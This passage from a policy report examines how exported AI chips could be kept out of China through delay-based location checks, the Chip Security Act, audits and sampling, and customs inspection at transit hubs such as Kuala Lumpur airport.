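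The main American concern does not require such precision. If an answer reaches Singapore in less than 20 milliseconds, or 13 on the stricter assumption, the chip cannot be in Hainan or anywhere further north in China. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur with a mediocre connection could easily pass. Verification is harder close to China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time it needs to sign its answer. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion.

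The method would meet only part of the request Zafrul described in March 2025. It could show that a server had not gone to China, but not that it was in the data centre it was sold to.

### The H100 prototype and the cost

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have made a rudimentary version work on Nvidia's H100 chips, but they give no figures for its accuracy. Advanced AI chips already have unique cryptographic identities, so much of the remaining work is in software. The manufacturer would have to make sure each chip had a securely stored key and add firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, to handle the landmark's messages.

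They estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a network serving one million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. The highest annual estimate for the network equals the price of about 31 of the servers reported seized in Malaysia in October 2026.

These estimates do not include the staff needed to follow up failed checks, and they do not settle who should run the landmarks. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD would build the network, and BIS could periodically ask exporters or users to start a check. This would be cheaper for BIS, but BIS would have to trust companies to report problems with their own customers. Malaysia would have to trust a foreign company to judge whether servers on its territory were in the right place.

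People who control parts of the network can manipulate the measurements, so the limits are less certain than they would be if they depended on physics alone. Avellar and Grunewald still give the method their highest rating for effectiveness and their lowest for intrusiveness, because a check that can be evaded is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive.

### Servers in crates and warehouses

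The method's main limit is that it cannot locate a server travelling from the factory to the buyer. A chip in a crate is switched off, so it cannot receive the landmark's message or sign an answer until someone installs and connects it in a data centre.

In the earlier example of the pallet at Kuala Lumpur airport, delay-based verification would not warn officers before the flight to Hong Kong. If the servers never reached Johor, the first sign would be that the chips had not made contact. A rule could require the chips to make first contact within, say, 30 days of delivery, but by then the servers could have been in China for four weeks.

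Storage causes the same problem. If the missing Megaspeed chips that Nvidia says it later found in warehouses were switched off, they could not have responded to a landmark. An automatic system could not have distinguished a chip on a shelf in Malaysia from one that had left the country, so somebody would still have had to visit the warehouses.

The method is more useful once a chip has begun to answer location checks, because a missed check can then trigger an alarm. Suppose the chips in a Johor data centre have to answer every hour and someone switches off 30 servers at 20:15. They miss the checks at 21:00 and 22:00, and the system raises an alarm after the second. Workers would still have to unbolt and pack the servers, and the drive to Kuala Lumpur airport takes about five hours. Malaysian officers would have time to phone the data centre and, if the explanation was unsatisfactory, look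 for the truck.

However, chips also stop reporting for ordinary reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff had to replace about 0.45% of the chips each year. In a fleet of 500,000 chips, that would be 2,250 replacements a year, or about six a day. Network faults would add many more interruptions. If one chip in a thousand missed its daily check, the fleet would generate 500 alerts a day.

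Most of these cases would be easy to resolve. If a single chip stops responding, it is probably broken, and if a whole data centre does, it has probably lost its connection. Thirty servers that stop responding while those around them still do would warrant a closer look. A chip registry, the central record of serial numbers, owners and authorised locations, would show whether the owner had announced a move.

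### The bill of May 2025 and China's complaint

On 15 May 2025, a bipartisan group of eight House members led by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters (2025). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that exported AI chips have "mechanisms that implement location verification, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate". Delay-based verification was one way to comply, but the bill did not require it.

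The sponsors also suggested that countries buying the chips could benefit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) says that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI systems, and that supplying partners with advanced computing can build goodwill. The Senate text adds that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and "larger shipments of advanced computing hardware" to more partners. For Malaysia, this suggested that it might be easier to buy chips whose location could be verified as outside China. But these passages express only the opinion of Congress and do not require BIS to approve any licences.

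On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

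Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer that rejected kill switches, which are hidden controls that would let an outsider disable a chip. He argued that any built-in secret access would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in 1993 that gave the authorities a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

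Reber distinguished such hidden controls from optional software that a device's owner can see and switch off, such as the functions that find a lost phone. Location verification can be acceptable under this distinction. The landmark records which chip answered and how quickly, without needing to read the customer's data or control the chip. In the Singapore example, this information would not even reveal which country the chip was in.

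China's suspicion is still understandable, because a Chinese customer cannot easily inspect everything Nvidia's firmware does, and a company that can add a location check through a firmware update could, in principle, add other functions the same way. China also has an interest in discouraging tracking, because tracking would make it harder for Chinese companies to obtain smuggled chips. The complaint therefore gives no reason to think the H20 had a backdoor, but it shows that compulsory location checks could reduce Nvidia's sales where it is allowed to sell.

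Some American critics make a similar argument about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could create new weaknesses in the chips and the systems they power, including those of allied countries. This is a serious concern if the feature is badly designed, because attackers can target any part of a chip that accepts outside messages. Avellar and Grunewald's design would reduce the risk by limiting the location check's connection to the rest of the chip. The feature would add little exposure to chips that already perform attestation for other purposes, provided the firmware is sound and independent experts can examine it.

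### Nvidia's fleet software

The software that Nvidia described in December 2025 followed the distinction Reber had made. Customers could choose to install it to monitor large numbers of chips, including their temperature, power use and condition. Location verification was one possible use. Nvidia said the software could only report data, not operate the chips or switch them off.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the location function estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and it would first be available on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. It would therefore leave out many of the chips already in use. A customer planning to divert servers would also have no reason to install a voluntary program.

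On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would now have to use the software, renamed Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to Huang and the board.

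The new rule is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, so it does not require Malaysia's permission. It targets one of the two smuggling routes that CNAS simulated, in which genuine cloud companies send some of their servers on to China. A neocloud in Johor would now find it harder to divert servers without Nvidia noticing that some of the chips had stopped responding.

The rule does not cover the other route CNAS describes, in which shell companies buy from resellers, unless the shell company presents itself as a neocloud, and such a company can lie about its line of business as well as its identity. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would have to act against its own large customers when their chips stopped reporting. BIS audits could correct for this if officials received the underlying measurements as well as Nvidia's conclusions.

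### What the committee approved

Supporters of the Chip Security Act did not want to leave location checks to Nvidia. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted the bill as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The amendment gave the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days and required a mechanism that "permits location verification". Congress did not enact it that year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

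The unanimous vote was for a weaker bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the original and quotes the most important passages at length. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training. The table shows the main changes.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism required | within 180 days | within one year |
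| Purpose of the mechanism | verify location | verify whether the chip has been diverted |
| Rules for reporting diversion or tampering | within 180 days | within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them |

The most important change in the March text is its purpose. It requires a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a country of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". The definition of such a mechanism is broad enough to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman reads the text as letting Commerce choose among about four options, including delay-based verification. The department could therefore implement the law through periodic server counts, without requiring any chip to report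 its location.

This flexibility has advantages, since audits can find chips in a warehouse and work for older chips that cannot use the new software. They may also be better at confirming that a server is in a particular building. But periodic audits cannot show what happens between visits, so a law that relied on them alone would not provide real-time tracking.

Even with automatic checks, the March text would not guarantee that BIS learns of a diversion quickly. It directs the Commerce Department to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism first. This would spare BIS thousands of reports about broken chips and cables, but the delay could outlast the hours in which officers might still find a server. In the invented example above, the truck reaches Kuala Lumpur airport the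 same night, so a company that took three days to investigate would report the loss after the servers had left Malaysia.

A later version weakened the reporting duty again. The March version required the Commerce Department's final rule to include the duty, but under the text that Huizenga submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026, the rule "may include" it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If the rule omits it, a company that notices its chips have disappeared would have no obligation under the act to tell BIS.

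The committee's text also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the department should be required to keep this record. The argument is persuasive because a location check needs an authorised location to compare against. If BIS does not know that a chip belongs in Johor, and a check places it within 200 kilometres of Singapore, officials learn only that it is outside China.

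The bill's coverage would grow slowly because it applies only when companies export, reexport or transfer chips after the requirement takes effect. A server already running in Malaysia would be covered if its owner sold it to another company, but could otherwise stay there without any new mechanism.

### Whether chips can do it

The chip industry opposed even the weaker bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

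Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, physicist and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia was much more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives had said they could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled that they "never put anything in writing" but responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests for comment.

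Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's actions support it. The company confirmed in December 2025, three months before the association's objection, that it was developing location verification. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, it told foreign neoclouds to use software with that function. Nvidia probably would not impose this on its customers if it thought the technique did not work.

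Both statements can still be sincere. The association represents many chip companies, and some may be less prepared than Nvidia. A company can also be confident that its latest chips can respond to a landmark server but doubt that every covered chip will do so reliably for years in data centres it does not control. "Untested" is a fair description of a system at that scale, since the public evidence is mainly a rudimentary prototype and a commercial program with no published error rates.

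The industry's claim that the requirement is infeasible is harder to defend, because the March text allows physical audits and requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. If location software failed on some chips, the Commerce Department could require audits for those chips instead. The industry has a stronger argument about cost and error. Suppose that 0.1% of chips that had not been diverted failed a check and the company had to report each one. A cloud provider with 100,000 such chips would have 100 cases to explain, and its customers might prefer a supplier whose chips did not need explanations.

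The best way to settle the question would be a public trial in several countries, with some chips in locations unknown to the people running the landmarks. It could measure how often a chip fails the check when it is where it is declared to be, and how tight the distance limits are in practice. Singapore, Johor and Batam would be a demanding place to start.

### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the American military. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach other measures to it. In 2025, Nvidia, with support from the White House, successfully lobbied to keep another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, out of that year's bill.

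Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that three chip measures might go into the new defence bill. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) write that the measures gained momentum after revelations that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang denied sharing sensitive information.

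On 3 December, shortly before opening Huang's hearing, Senator Tim Scott approved including all three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, as chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the measures needed. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the measures, said that every exported chip should carry a tag showing which country it ends up in.

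The Chip Security Act is less strict than Warren's summary makes it sound. Faisal reports that either location tracking or inventory monitoring would satisfy it. The same choice was in the March text, between an automatic check and a count of the servers.

The other two measures address problems that location checks cannot solve. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it also addresses Chinese companies' use of overseas chips over the internet. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

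The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. It combines a version that the committee approved in June with one that the House passed in July. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the text includes the Chip Security Act and reports that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The House could vote that week. As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law because both chambers still had to approve the text and the president had to sign it.

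If the bill became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines unchanged, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. The department would have until December 2028 to study stronger ones and until December 2030 to require them.

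## March to September 2026: the Super Micro indictment and checks after delivery

The Chip Security Act would let companies count their servers periodically instead of making the chips report their location. A criminal case in New York shows how such a count can fail. On 19 March 2026, a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, US prosecutors announced charges against three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. The prosecutors allege that the men conspired to divert AI servers to China and deceived the people who came to check the servers.

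### The charges and the alleged route

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, each man faced one count of conspiring to violate export control law, with a maximum of 20 years in prison, and two other conspiracy counts, for smuggling and for defrauding the United States, with a maximum of five years each. The department did not name the company, which is not a defendant, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the same day that the men were associated with it.

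According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and declared itself the end user, while brokers had already lined up customers in China. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them and send them to China without a US licence.

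News reports usually put the value of the case at $2.5 billion, which is what the Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said that all of those servers went to China. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a firmer figure of at least $510 million for servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price of the servers reported seized in Malaysia in October 2026, that would be about 1,250 servers.

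Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, as Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and his trial is due to start in March 2027. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not show what Liaw knew or did.

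On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed has denied smuggling. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for, and one of them develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The alleged link to Megaspeed could also affect estimates of the size of the problem, because Epoch AI's list may count some chips twice if its two largest cases, the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed's missing chips, overlap.

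### What a delivery record and a visit can prove

If the allegations are true, the diversion began after the Southeast Asian company received the servers. An air waybill, a receiving report and a shipment tracker would all have shown a normal delivery to the declared buyer.

Super Micro's compliance staff carried out an audit in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected a warehouse that December. The indictment alleges that the conspirators misled both about what was on site, because the real servers had already left for China. The U.S. Department of Justice said only that the conspirators attempted to deceive the officer, and it did not announce what the officer concluded.

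Even a perfect count in August would have come three months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone. An inspection can confirm only what is in a building that day, and only if the inspector can tell a genuine, working server from a dummy.

Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company send the names and credentials of its representatives before a visit, so that inspectors can check who is showing them around. They say inspectors should also test whether the equipment works, since a serial number on a label can be forged. Better still, inspectors could screen by serial number first and then use attestation to verify the identity of a sample of powered-on chips. This takes more time and requires the owner to have installed the servers, so it can't be done while they are in a warehouse.

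### Four kinds of check

Avellar and Grunewald rate each check by how well it would work against state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind intermediaries, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. "High" means that all of them would find the check difficult to evade, "medium" that a sophisticated one could evade it, and "low" that a moderately resourced one could evade it alone. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on experiments. The last column of the table compares each check with continuous tracking.

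| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Role beside continuous tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Not invasive | Establishes where each chip should be |
| Site visit | High | Invasive | Finds chips that are stored or switched off |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Could replace location reports for one room |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | Follows up an alarm without a journey |
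| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Tests single chips, even if switched off |

Document tracing compares the export licence, if there is one, and the declared end user with the other documents. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly prepared false records to pass this kind of check, so the documents might well have matched. Tracing is still necessary because every other check needs a record to compare the servers with.

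Before a site visit, the data centre submits its inventory, a rack map and its receiving logs. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample, take photographs stamped with the time and location, and report any discrepancies. Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where something already looks wrong. Their "high" rating seems generous if inspectors only read labels, but it is easier to defend if they also power up the machines.

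Video is cheaper and can be used in two ways. Fixed cameras can record a server room continuously, a method the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to monitor nuclear material. Each camera would carry a secret key that proves where its footage came from, and a second camera would record any tampering with it. In data centres without fixed cameras, an employee can carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Both methods rate only "medium" because they are vulnerable to faked footage, which AI has made easier to produce.

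The fixed cameras come closest to real-time tracking, since an alarm could sound when someone removes a rack. But a camera shows only the room it is in, and a smuggler would have no reason to declare the warehouse where smuggled servers are kept. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country when deciding what to inspect.

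### Asking for a chip back

Under a random return request, owners would send chips to inspectors, who usually visit the site instead. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central chip registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office in the same country, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would confirm each chip's identity and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

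The deadline is weak evidence by itself, since a flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want owners to use an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the chip.

Unlike a site visit by American officers, this method does not need Malaysia's permission, because an owner can take a chip to the embassy voluntarily or to meet a licence condition. It also works for chips in storage.

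The burden on owners would be modest for older servers. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults. BIS would request another 300 and could lend replacements while it examined them. The burden would be greater for the newest systems, in which several chips share one board, because the owner might have to send the whole board. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. To limit the cost, BIS could start in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

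### How many chips to check

Nobody has to examine every chip to discover that a large number are missing. If inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list, the probability that at least one of them turns out to be missing is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

If 5% of the chips are missing, each check has a 95% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance of this happening 60 times in a row is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so inspectors who make 60 checks have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, they need about 300 checks for the same chance.

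| Share missing | Detection with 60 checks | Detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

Sixty checks are about as informative for a fleet of 200,000 chips as for one of 2,000. But if 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip fleet went missing, 60 checks would more likely than not miss the loss. Those chips would fill 125 servers, worth about $51 million at the October 2026 price.

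The checks also have to be independent, which means 60 checks should cover 60 different servers. Smugglers move whole servers, so an inspector learns little more from examining all eight chips in one server than from examining one of them.

The formula assumes that inspectors have a list of the chips' serial numbers. They have to choose a sample from the list beforehand and ask to see those chips. If they instead scan 300 chips they find in a data centre, all 300 will be present, however many others are missing. Without a list, they can detect only obvious discrepancies, such as a building far too small for the number of servers its owner has bought.

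BIS does not have such a list. Licence applications and export filings give quantities and buyers, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these add up past shipments and do not show what a site holds now. A list also goes out of date. If owners replace 0.45% of their chips a year and nobody records it, 300 checks against a year-old list have a 74% chance of finding at least one chip missing for an innocent reason. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, technology alone cannot verify that owners have scrapped obsolete chips.

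In Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, ten random checks against a complete list of 136,000 chips would have had a 99% chance of exposing a gap of 50,000. But if the chips were in other warehouses, as Nvidia later said, the failed checks would have justified an investigation but not proved diversion.

Small samples can also be falsely reassuring. In 2024 a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had evaded export controls, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Prosecutors date the alleged scheme to the same period. If 5% of the company's transactions had been suspect, a random sample of 11 would have had only a 43% chance of including one, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it.

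The formula assumes that an inspector who asks for a missing chip will notice that it is missing. If every missing chip has been replaced with a convincing substitute bearing its serial number, reading 3,000 labels will fail just as reading 60 would. Attesting 60 chips would therefore be better than reading 3,000 labels.

### What BIS can manage

BIS is a small agency for the number of goods it controls. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the gap in its resources.

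In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. BIS may have added posts since. Officials flown in from the United States and commercial staff at embassies also carry out end-use checks. In recent years there have been roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year worldwide, covering everything from aircraft parts to machine tools.

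If an inspection took four working days, including travel and paperwork, an officer who did nothing else could make close to 60 a year. That might be enough to visit each of Malaysia's largest data centres once, but a server diverted the day after a visit could be gone for a year before the next one. Automatic location checks would help BIS decide where to send its officers.

### Private auditors

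BIS could also increase the number of checks by letting private firms do them. Grunewald and Onni Aarne, also of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued for this in March 2026. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would accredit independent auditors, who could trace documents, inspect data centres, run video tours and review how exporters vet their customers. The auditors would file standard reports on a BIS platform, and BIS staff would concentrate on the suspicious ones. No such accreditation system exists yet. BIS could create demand for it by making an audit a condition of an export licence.

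Private auditors would also have the advantage of not needing official powers abroad, because they would enter data centres by contract. Malaysia could still object to a firm collecting information on its territory for a foreign government, and data centres would worry about an auditor that also works for their competitors.

The most serious objection is that if exporters or data centres choose and pay their auditors, a firm that finds too many problems may lose its clients. Financial auditing has the same weakness. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

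There is good evidence that different rules can reduce this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. BIS could adopt the same rules, though smugglers of AI servers have far more money at stake than most factory owners and may try harder to deceive or bribe an auditor.

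Repeating some of the audits would also be a good use of BIS's few officers. If an auditing firm filed false reports on 5% of its sites, 60 repeat inspections at randomly chosen sites would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the falsely reported sites. One officer could do 60 inspections in about a year.

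## October 2026: the Kuala Lumpur airport seizure and the obstacles at transit hubs

Inspectors who visit data centres will not find servers that only pass through a Malaysian airport. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 30 such servers on 15 October 2026. They suspect that a smuggling network was using the airport as a stopover between two other Asian countries.

### The October seizure

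At about 11:30 that morning, the officers inspected a warehouse in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can wait for their next flight without incurring import duty. According to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026), the servers had arrived under a single air waybill, declared as electronic components. Customs valued them at RM49.5 million, or about $12.2 million, and announced the seizure on 28 October.

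Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, said the servers were due to leave without the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that she believes the smugglers chose Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the next leg of the journey. Customs called in a Malaysian firm that had arranged the shipment, but had arrested nobody when it announced the seizure.

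Officials did not name the two countries, the chip maker, the buyer or the Malaysian firm. They described the search only as an inspection and did not explain why officers chose that warehouse. Officers may have acted on a tip. Malaysian customs acts on foreign tips in drug cases, and Bernama's *Drug Smuggling Attempts Worth RM6.65 Mln Foiled* (2025) describes a container search at Port Klang that followed information from Saudi Arabia. Aspalila linked the servers to a network behind five smuggling attempts in 2026, which makes a random find less likely, although officers may have discovered the link only after the search.

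One of the five cases was the seizure on 5 June of 72 servers labelled "computer components" in the same free zone. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) reports that customs detained one suspect and opened an investigation under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the basis of the permit rule. The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, so they were probably newer or larger models. The two seizures total RM102.4 million, and customs put the total for all five cases at more than RM100 million, so the other three may have been small.

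In November, attention in Malaysia moved to Megaspeed. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" (Teoh). Three days later his ministry, which was by then working with customs to check for re-exports, said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix rents space were routine and did not clear anyone (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Megaspeed has announced an audit of its own inventory (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Customs did not connect Megaspeed with the airport servers when it announced the seizure.

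### What the seizure proves about the permit rule

The case shows that Malaysian officers will hold AI servers in transit, even in a free zone. The Next Web (2026) described the June seizure as a sign that "the controls have teeth". That description fits the officers' actions, but the permit procedure apparently detected nothing.

The officers may not have needed the permit rule. Giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967, as MITI reminded companies in November (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)), so officers who found 30 servers labelled as electronic components could probably have held them before July 2025 too. A shipment with an accurate label and no permit would test the rule better.

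A conviction for the missing permit might be difficult. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe a narrow reading under which the rule covers only shipments with a known or suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also treats such a link as the trigger. A Malay Mail headline about the October case mentioned "potential military uses", but most military uses of a computer don't involve weapons of mass destruction. The defence could also dispute whether the chips exceed the directive's performance limits, and nobody outside the investigation can check this until officials name the model.

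The seizure also leaves open how many servers get through. The number of attempts depends on the share that customs detects:

attempts = cases found ÷ share detected

Five detected cases imply ten attempts if customs detects half of them, and 250 if it detects 2%. The servers seized in June and October were worth about $25 million together, less than 2% of the $1.5 billion a year implied by Juniewicz's estimate of $3 billion in smuggling through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. However, the seizures come from a different year, and the estimate is uncertain.

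### Five tonnes in a day's cargo

Kuala Lumpur's airport handles roughly 700,000 tonnes of cargo a year, or 1,900 tonnes a day. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging. If the 30 seized servers each weighed that much, they totalled about five tonnes, or 0.3% of one day's cargo. DHL has also opened an expanded gateway in Kuala Lumpur that can handle four times as many shipments as the old one (DHL, 2024).

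Malaysian customs does not appear to publish the share of air cargo it opens. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime usually puts the share for sea containers worldwide at less than 2%, and the US screening system for air cargo selects less than 0.5% of shipments for manual review.

A rough calculation shows why the shares are so low. If consignments average 200 kilograms, the 1,900 tonnes that arrive each day amount to 9,500 consignments. If two officers need an hour to open and check each one, inspecting 2% of them would take 48 officers working eight-hour shifts. Inspecting all of them would take almost 2,400 officers, and many flights would leave without their cargo.

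Airlines must already screen international air cargo for explosives or accept it from an approved shipper. But X-ray operators are looking for bombs, and a server looks like a computer on their screens, which is consistent with a label such as "computer components".

### Customs codes

Customs officers therefore have to choose what to open, and the customs code on a declaration gives them little help. Nearly all countries use the Harmonized System, a catalogue of goods in which the first six digits of each code are the same everywhere. An AI server and an ordinary web server that costs a few thousand dollars both normally fall under 8471.50, which covers the processing units of computers. Circuit boards and other computer parts usually go under 8473.30, and processor chips under 8542.31. None of these codes depends on how fast the chip is.

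Export controls depend on speed. Malaysia's category for advanced chips mirrors the American one, according to Baker McKenzie, so officials in both countries can use the same technical limits. But in Malaysia's notice to the WTO, the field for customs codes contains only "00". Customs software cannot tell controlled servers from uncontrolled ones declared under customs code 8471.50 unless the declaration also gives the model.

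Countries can add their own digits to customs codes to separate AI servers from other computers, but the six shared digits change only when the World Customs Organization revises the system, next in January 2028. A new code would make trade statistics much more useful but would help enforcement less, because a smuggler who declares a server as an electronic component will also use the code for electronic components.

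Value and weight may be better clues. At the weight assumed above, the October servers cost about $2,400 per kilogram, compared with about $330 per kilogram for a $10,000 web server that weighs 30 kilograms. Smugglers can lie about the value, but the airline weighs the cargo itself because it charges by weight and has to balance the aircraft. Officers could look for boxes that weigh as much as AI servers but have labels that do not match that weight.

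### Free zones and short stops

Malaysia's Free Zones Act 1990 allows companies in a free commercial zone to trade goods, split large consignments, repack and relabel them, and send them on. This helps distributors, who can fly in one large shipment and divide it among buyers in five countries without paying Malaysian duty on goods that nobody in Malaysia will use. But each of these activities can also separate a server from the papers that describe it.

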